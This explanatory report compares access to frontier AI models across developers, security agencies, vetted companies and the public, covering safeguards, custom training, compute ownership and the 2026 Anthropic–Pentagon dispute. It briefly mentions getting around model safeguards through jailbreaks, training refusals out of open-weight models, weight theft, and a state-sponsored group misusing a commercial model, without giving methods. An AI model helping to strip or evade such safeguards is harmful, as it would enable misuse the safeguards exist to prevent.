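# Unequal access to frontier AI among militaries, intelligence agencies, companies and the public

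## What does unequal access to frontier AI consist of?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them and use them first. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and selected businesses may then get access before the public does, or receive versions that ordinary customers cannot buy, such as ones that refuse fewer requests or have extra training for a particular job. On 26 June 2026, for example, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could restore access to its model Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Government customers do not always get access before the public. GPT-5.6 was released publicly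 in July, before US federal customers could get it through their own authorised service, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

Knowing how a model is made and what it takes to run one helps show what differs between users in such cases.

### How developers make, run and restrict a model

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages in which developers set these numbers. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model processes text, images and audio, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller sets of chosen examples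 or with rewards for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing power used to make a model is called its training compute.

Running a trained model also takes computing power, called inference compute. More of it improves answers, because current models can work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they reply. It also lets an organisation do more work by running many copies of the model at once. Ten thousand copies need far more chips than one, but no further training.

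Safeguards stop a model from helping with some tasks. Some are built into the weights through post-training, which teaches the model to refuse. Others operate outside the model, as filters on requests and answers or as checks on who holds the account. An unrestricted model is one that its developer supplies with some or all of these safeguards removed. A custom-trained model has had further training for one customer, often on data that others do not have. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that such training typically takes far less expertise and computing power than training a new model. A related technique, distillation, copies part of one model's ability by training another model on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* records that researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, though distillation needs a stronger model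 to copy from and so cannot by itself advance the frontier.

Access to a model depends heavily on who holds its weights. The holder can run the model without the developer's oversight, switch off external filters, train away refusals and make more copies. RAND, a US research organisation, concludes in its work on protecting weights from theft that an attacker who obtained them would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and do the same things, and the developer cannot recall those weights. Most customers of a closed model can do none of this. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back for as long as the developer and its government allow. Defense One reported that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in 2026 because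 of an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

Running a model takes chips as well as weights, so a thief or a small state with a stolen model would still lack much of what its developer has.

### The four groups

Developers train the models and use them in their own work. This use, before or without a model's release, is called internal deployment. Security agencies are a state's armed forces, intelligence services and cyber agencies. Some AI laws largely do not apply to them because of a national security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence uses. Government testers such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, are close to this group, although testing a model for dangers differs from using it in operations.

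Vetted companies receive a model, or its restricted functions, through trusted access, meaning release only to approved users. The developer, the government or both may vet them. For example, when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June, it shared details of its first partners with the authorities, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The public is everyone else, including most businesses and most scientists.

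These groups are not uniform. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, treats independent evaluators, who test models for safety, as a separate community whose needs differ from those of companies defending their networks. Nationality also divides people within the groups. The US directive of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's newest models covered every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees.

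### Five things that can be unequal

The most obvious difference is **time**. Developers necessarily have a model before anyone else, sometimes by months. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 (*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI also had a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and would stay in-house for months. Some models are never released. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* expected developers to keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half thought that companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and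 only a fifth expected public release. That is a small sample, and several interviewees named commercial pressure as a reason to release.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes reserving "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research, whether or not outsiders can also use them. It calls models withheld from outsiders "unreleased". The distinction matters for safety because a publicly available model can still do dangerous work inside a company, but unreleased models matter more for a comparison of access.

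Governments can also get models earlier than others. US Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement for frontier models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers who take part give the federal government these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Leicht, in an essay on restricted access, describes a longer queue that might form, with defenders first, then customers who seem unlikely to abuse the model, then everyone else, perhaps only once the model is no longer the newest.

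**Safeguards** can differ even when the model is the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. CAISI told Reuters that developers frequently give it versions with reduced guardrails so that its staff can probe for national security risks (*Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that developers' own employees could also work under lighter safeguards, but says this is speculative because outsiders have little insight into internal systems.

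**Customisation** changes what a model knows or how it behaves. Anthropic describes its Claude Gov models, built exclusively for US national security customers, as better at working with intelligence documents and with languages that matter to those customers. They also refuse less often when a user gives them classified material, so their safeguards differ from those of the public models. Training on secret data would go further. In March 2026 The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the Pentagon planned to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could process such data but could not be trained on it. A model given a secret report can use it only for the task at hand, whereas training on the report changes the model's weights, so any later answer can draw on the report's contents.

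**Quantity** of use depends on inference compute, and so on chips and money. Large developers have far more of both than most of their customers. Even paying customers face limits. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for about two weeks and then charge separately for its use until it had enough capacity. Companies that paid by consumption had full access from launch day, at $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two customers with the same model on the same day can therefore get very different amounts of work from it.

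**Knowledge** of what a model can do is the least visible of the five. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and deploy the most advanced models, and least about those in internal use. Agencies also keep secrets. The NSA's deputy director would not say which models his agency uses, and developers outside the classified process cannot see the threshold for a covered frontier model. Even those who have a model may not know it can do something until someone thinks to test for it. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell, yet in the company's test they did this better than specialised protein models. The many outside users of open-weight models have an advantage here, because more people can look for uses and flaws.

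A group's position on one of these scales is a poor guide to its position on another. Security agencies may have unrestricted or custom-trained models and still wait for ordinary ones. In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's public debut, Fortune (2026) reported on ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok for US service members, both for sensitive but unclassified information. Most military work is unclassified, so a delay in getting models for it affects more staff than special access in a classified facility does. A developer has the newest model and usually the most chips, but it lacks the agencies' secret data. A vetted company may have a model's cyber safeguards lifted but its biology safeguards still in place.

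### An invented example

Suppose an intelligence agency runs an unrestricted model that was the best in the world six months ago, and a member of the public subscribes to today's best model with all its safeguards on.

Both want to repair a fault that runs through a large piece of ordinary business software. The safeguards aren't meant to block this work, so the subscriber has the better tool. How much better depends on how fast AI is improving. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that the complexity of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it increases by a factor of about 1.8 in six months, and a faster rate would favour the subscriber further.

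Suppose both now ask for a working attack on a newly discovered software flaw, to test their own networks. The subscriber's model refuses. The agency's model complies, but that helps only if a six-month-old model is good enough to write the attack. If only the newest generation can do it, the agency gets an attack that doesn't work, and the subscriber gets one only by finding a way around the safeguards. With enough skill and hardware, the subscriber could also download an open-weight model and train it not to refuse. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models roughly a year behind the best closed ones. If that still held, the agency's lead on this task would be about six months, although comparing only the two original models would make it look unlimited.

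The last task is to read and cross-reference a huge archive of harmless documents in a single day, using 10,000 copies of a model at once. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, it produces 4.32 million tokens in a day. At Fable 5's launch price, that output costs $216 per copy and $2.16 million in total, before any charge for the text the copies read. Few subscribers could pay this, and the developer might not have enough capacity to sell. The agency can do the task if it owns or rents enough chips, but without them it is no better off than the subscriber. Its older model is probably good enough, since the work can be split into many fairly easy pieces. Running 10,000 copies may help little with a problem that depends on one step the older model can't do.

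So the agency is behind on the coding task, ahead on the attack if its model is good enough, and ahead on the archive if it has enough computers. The developer may well beat both on all three, because it has the newest model and a large stock of chips, and can lift the safeguards.

### From an access gap to an advantage

An access gap is the difference between what two groups can do with the AI available to each at the same time. As the example suggests, it has to be stated for a particular task. A strategic advantage is a better position against a rival, and it depends on skill, organisation and how the rival can respond, as well as on access. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

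Privileged access to a model and an advantage from using AI can each exist without the other. RUSI cites a case from late 2025, reported by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets. The attackers had skill and a purpose but no privileged model, and they built their own software around a commercially available one. Conversely, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would gain its owner almost nothing. They expect small improvements to matter much more in direct competition, such as trading or litigation, where a slight lead over the other side may win most of the reward.

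How much advantage a gap gives depends on lead time, which is how long a second group takes to reach what the first can do now. Pilz and colleagues give a simple model in which a developer's achievable performance rises with its spending on training compute, while the spending needed for any fixed performance falls as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. If that cost halves every *h* months, and a follower spends one *k*-th of what the leader spent, the follower arrives after *h* × log₂ *k* months. In their historical figures, chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years and, for image recognition, the compute needed halves every nine months. Together these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months, so a follower with an eighth of the leader's budget would be some 20 months late. The numbers are old and only illustrate the mechanism. Distillation, theft or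 the release of weights can shorten the wait drastically, because the follower no longer has to train from scratch.

Meanwhile, the leader's own spending also buys more. The access gap can therefore be permanent even though each ability eventually spreads to others, and even if it spreads quickly.

Whether early access gives an advantage depends on what the holder can finish before others catch up, and on whether the effect outlasts the lead. Suppose a defender needs three months to find and repair the flaws in a power grid's software. A four-month lead over attackers is enough to finish the job, and the repairs remain useful after the lead ends. With only a one-month lead, most of the flaws would remain open. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that the time before dangerous capabilities spread limits how well society's protective measures work. They add that a company may keep its customers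 and economies of scale after its model is no longer the best.

Lead time is the gap between the day one group gains an ability and the day another does. It is hard to observe because a developer or agency that keeps an ability to itself also does not disclose when it gained that ability.

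## Who has access to which models, and who decides?

Security agencies rarely say which models they run. Some of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials, and the most detailed account comes from Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuit against the US government. Both sides had to tell judges how a military customer receives a model and what its developer can do to it afterwards.

### How a model reaches a government

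Defense One points out that a government's "access" to a model may mean several things. An agency can use a service that the company controls, install a version inside a government environment such as a classified network, or receive the model for a limited purpose such as testing the security of classified networks. Testing bodies like CAISI also get models in order to examine the models themselves.

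A developer that runs its model as a service can change it or switch it off at any moment, but it has much less control over a copy inside a government network. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic provides its model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and cloud providers and the Pentagon then run their own tests before approving it for use. After that the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read users' prompts. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and offer that as a replacement. Most of this comes from Anthropic's own sworn statements, which the government did not rebut.

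Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic therefore relies on customers to follow its usage policy, which lists what they may not do with the model. If the military broke the policy inside a classified network, Anthropic would have no direct way to find out.

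That leaves training as the developer's main influence on a model after delivery. The model may still refuse requests it was trained to refuse. This point became central to the government's case.

### What agencies are known to use

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the policy for these customers had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and carry out some intelligence collection. A government might want a separate version because the commercial model can refuse its requests. In 2025 the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the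 arrangement to suit the agency's work.

OpenAI sells federal agencies a government-authorised version of its enterprise service and offers ChatGPT Mil to military staff. The Pentagon also has other suppliers. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

Much less is on the record about the NSA. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he would not say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. The public knows about its work with Mythos only from unnamed sources. In April, Axios reported, citing two such sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. At the time, Anthropic had given the model to only about 40 organisations, through a programme for cyber defenders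 called Project Glasswing. In August, current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Neither report indicates how many staff use the model or how well it performs.

The only report on British access comes from Axios, which wrote that the UK's intelligence services had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, the government body set up to test frontier models. If so, the institute's role extends beyond testing models to giving intelligence services access to them.

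The Chinese armed forces can at least download and adapt any open-weight model, Chinese or American, without asking a supplier. State-sponsored Chinese hackers have also used a commercially available model, in an operation that Anthropic described in late 2025. These facts don't show whether Chinese developers supply the People's Liberation Army with unreleased or custom-trained models, and a comparison with the NSA would require that information.

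### When governments wait longer than the public

Customers approved by the Trump administration got GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the public in July and ordinary federal customers in August. Some agencies may have had it earlier through testing or private arrangements, but most civil servants got it after the public did.

One cause is security approval. Federal agencies buy cloud services through the FedRAMP programme, which checks whether a service is safe enough for government data. Claude received approval at FedRAMP's "High" level in June 2025, and Anthropic's clearance to support Top Secret work took 18 months of vetting. The wait of only weeks for GPT-5.6 suggests that later models can follow faster once their supplier has been vetted.

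Politics can also cause delay. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that in June 2026 agencies wanted Mythos but had no clear instructions on whether they could use it. The White House had tried to ban Anthropic's products, a court had blocked the ban, and officials had not said what should happen next. The same month, a presidential directive, NSPM-11, instructed defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

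### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The attempted ban grew out of a contract negotiation. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two restrictions, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

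From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. During this period, an Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that the company might one day stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object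 to that use. The government's record does not establish whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical.

On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the language. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

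Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Over the following days the Treasury, the State Department and several other departments began to remove Claude.

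Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning, Michael had written to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the challenges went to two different courts. The first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found no good reason to think that the company would sabotage its model. It also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

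The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

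FASCSA is broader than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. But on free speech, the two courts disagreed about the facts. The majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its public statements. The California court reviewed much the same record and found retaliation.

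Both rulings stand for now. The California injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and related measures by other agencies, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, while the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and those of its suppliers. Contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it.

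### Who should decide what the military does with a model?

The Pentagon's case can rest on who should set the rules, whether or not Anthropic is right about autonomous weapons. Laws already limit what the armed forces may do, and voters can replace the politicians who make them. If every supplier adds its own conditions, some of the rules on the use of force come from companies that nobody elected and that may change their terms when they like. Hegseth made this point when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the future of the armed forces.

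Commanders also need to know that their equipment will work, and they can't stop mid-operation to ask a supplier for an exception. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the D.C. Circuit found that concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is installed, but the concern remains because the Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. The court's majority wrote that the department could not use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

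But this second argument could be made against any developer, because they all shape their models through training. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also tests each version before use. It can reply that tests only find the refusals testers think to look for, but that is true of every supplier's model. Anthropic differs in having openly said that it is unwilling to support two uses. Whether that makes it less trustworthy than a company that promises to support everything is a matter of judgement.

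Anthropic argues that a lawful use of AI can still be unsafe. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a developer that has trained and tested a model is well placed to know how it fails. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to stay within the law offers little protection against uses the law does not cover.

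The company also relied on a business's general freedom to turn down work it thinks wrong, since a customer who dislikes its terms can go elsewhere. Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress never meant FASCSA to cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of such terms. She warned that Anthropic's successor would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a security threat. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, was among those who urged the full court to rehear the case.

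Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and Anthropic has never claimed a right to its business. The legal fight is over whether the government may also keep Anthropic out of other companies' work for the Pentagon. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the D.C. ruling, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without adequate protection would now be a supply-chain risk too.

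How much a company's refusal matters depends on how many suppliers there are. When several companies offer similar models and only one refuses, the military loses little, so the refusal neither gives the company a real veto over military decisions nor does much to prevent misuse. If only one company had a model good enough for the task, its terms could determine whether the military did the task at all. The Pentagon would then have its strongest objection and be most tempted to compel the company.

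### The Commerce Department directive of 12 June

The Pentagon's measures covered what the US government and its contractors could buy, while the Commerce Department restricted access for Anthropic's other customers. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RUSI, the justification was national security, together with a disagreement over a reported jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

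Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, including Americans. RUSI attributes this to the difficulty of complying in any other way. A company that sells access over the internet seldom knows its users' nationalities, and an American business customer may have foreign staff, so an order that bars only foreigners can lead the company to cut off all its customers.

White House limits on Mythos 5 also affected the US government. In late June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the NSA had lost access to the model, though others apparently kept it. This suggests that the parts that lost access were using a service run by Anthropic or one of its partners, since a copy on the NSA's own network would have kept working unless officials ordered staff to stop using it.

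The restrictions did not last long. Anthropic announced a partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June, and by August the administration had lifted the limits affecting the NSA. Relations had improved by then. After a G7 summit in June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security. Yet his government's lawyers were still defending the Pentagon's designation in November.

### Allies that depend on American suppliers

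The directive made no exception for allies. Its wording covered a British intelligence officer or a French power company as much as anyone else outside the United States. RUSI concludes that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wishes. It also notes that Executive Order 14409, which offers the US government an early look at new models, came out on the day Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, a move meant partly to win over European organisations. A company may be unable to keep such promises even if it makes them in good faith.

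Allies have responded with plans to develop their own AI. The European Commission has proposed measures to build up Europe's own AI tools and computing infrastructure. A group of companies in Britain that includes BAE Systems and Babcock plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence.

Open-weight models are a cheaper way for a government to protect its access to AI, because nobody can withdraw a copy it has already downloaded. These models are usually somewhat weaker, and using them sometimes means relying on a new foreign supplier. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Singapore fell out with Alibaba, it would keep the models it has but need another source for the next ones.

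A government can also buy American software and run it on its own servers. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for the Maven Smart System, a battlefield analysis platform made by the US company Palantir. Poland's defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that Poland would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* objects that local servers do not determine who updates the software or what Poland does if it wants to leave after three years. The minister answered that no European company could offer the same capabilities. France, by contrast, said in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier.

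### How far can each side cut off the other?

A developer can refuse to sign a contract, and it can stop a service that it runs itself. It has no technical means to take back a model installed on a classified network, so it can only decline to provide the next one. The effect of that refusal depends on how fast models improve and whether a rival will step in. In February 2026, OpenAI stepped in within hours. Replacing software that people already rely on takes longer, which is why Trump gave the Pentagon six months to replace it.

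The US government can do more, and faster. It can stop buying a company's products, tell its contractors to stop using them, and use export controls to take a model away from customers worldwide. Anthropic expected the February and March measures alone to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stood. Courts can undo some of this, but the California court took four weeks to suspend the ban and six months to strike it down. In the meantime, over a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. RUSI argues that a company in this position has little power to refuse when the government asks for "voluntary" early access to its models.

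Using this power also has drawbacks for the government. Its agencies want the best models, and the NSA kept using Mythos while its parent department was calling Anthropic a security risk. A government that bans one leading supplier also becomes more dependent on the others. So far the United States has had enough suppliers to take that risk.

Allied governments have much less to bargain with. They can refuse to buy American models, but they cannot order an American company to keep supplying them. If the US government tells the company to stop, they are left with whatever they have already installed or can build themselves.

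## Who holds the computing power?

A government needs chips to build AI models or to run them on its own terms, and companies now own most of the chips suited to AI. As recently as 2019, the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

### From public laboratories to companies

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that entered service between 2019 and early 2025. The researchers searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and the web. They counted a machine if it used chips suited to AI, stood on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time.

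In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership. Public capacity still grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7.

The largest company machines have also pulled further ahead of the largest public ones. By March 2025 El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company machines had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, the best public machine's performance relative to the best company machine halves every two years.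 Money explains much of this gap. El Capitan cost about $600 million and the hardware in Colossus about $7 billion. Governments also tend to build a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to serve customers.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues still think the shift is real, and possibly larger than they measured, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. That is a fair assumption about scientific computers, but an intelligence agency's machines would probably be missing from the dataset altogether.

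### Owners and users in 2026

More recent estimates start from chip makers' sales. Using this method, Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use and rent them from cloud companies, while Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, rather than how much they owned. It gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI has the highest estimate, at about 1.7 million (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), but Google DeepMind may well have used more.

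Developers are adding computing power quickly. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. Worldwide, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that the leading developers probably don't yet use most of the world's AI computing power. The rest runs advertising systems and other companies' software, among other things. A state that needed chips could therefore rent or requisition a great many without taking any from a frontier developer.

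### Government machines

The US Department of Energy runs the government's best-known supercomputers. Its newest, Lux, opened to scientists at Oak Ridge in November 2026 as the first machine built for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science. Lux has just over 4,000 AMD chips and a peak speed of 20 exaflops, or 20 billion billion operations a second, at the low precision that suits AI, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. That is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. AMD paid part of the cost and gets about half of the machine's time in return, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*.

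The US Department of Energy plans larger machines. Its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Equinox, expected in 2026, will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice will have 100,000. In July 2026 Argonne was asking industry how to build and pay for a centre with 100,000 chips, which may be Solstice or a successor to it. The laboratory expected the first phase alone to need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months, according to Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026). Two more machines, Mission and Vision, will go to Los Alamos for the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, according to the department's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

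The table compares some of these machines with the developers' computing power. The developers' figures are Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025. The figures for the government machines are rough conversions from published speeds and chip counts.

| Developer or machine | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 91% |
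| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 57% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 35% |
| Solstice (planned) | about 240,000 | 14% |
| El Capitan | about 44,000 | 2.5% |
| Lux | about 10,000 | 0.6% |

The Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, makes governments look much stronger in AI computing than they are. It ranks machines on high-precision arithmetic, which science needs and AI mostly doesn't, and companies seldom enter their largest machines. In November 2026, LineShine, at a national centre in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, was first and El Capitan second.

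### Classified capacity

These figures do not establish how much computing power security agencies have. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for providing those agencies with enough. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to a "buildout" of high-security computing facilities, but the memorandum states only that the roadmap "should include" such facilities, subject to Congress providing the money.

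Some computing capacity for the Pentagon's classified networks already exists, since the AI models on them must run on chips somewhere. It is unknown how many chips there are, who owns them and how heavily they are used.

Public estimates of ownership can't fill this gap. Epoch AI has no separate category for governments. ItCounts national laboratories under "other" owners and counts chips rented from a cloud company as that company's. Its worldwide total is based on chip makers' sales, so it might well include a secret purchase, but nobody could pick it out. An agency's tens of thousands of H100-equivalents would not stand out beside the roughly 6.1 million used by the five developers in the table. A secret fleet as large as OpenAI's would be much harder to supply and power unnoticed.

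### Researchers outside companies

Academic researchers have less computing power than companies or governments, and much of what they have is borrowed. The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot programme that began in January 2024, gives researchers time on machines lent by companies and federal agencies. Companies contributed about $100 million in kind over its first two years, according to veda.ng, a personal site that takes the estimate from the National Science Foundation. That averages about $50 million a year, a thousandth of what OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026.

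Universities also have some large machines. In November 2026 the University of Texas opened Horizon, funded by the National Science Foundation, to its first users. Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, describes it as the most powerful academic supercomputer in the United States. Britain's AI Research Resource and the European Union's AI Factories give researchers time on publicly funded machines. Europe's JUPITER ranked fifth in the November Top500 list of supercomputers.

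Governments elsewhere are also starting more AI projects. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, lists more new government-backed infrastructure projects worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. According to Epoch AI, projects that foreign governments back or assist made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of the resulting machines.

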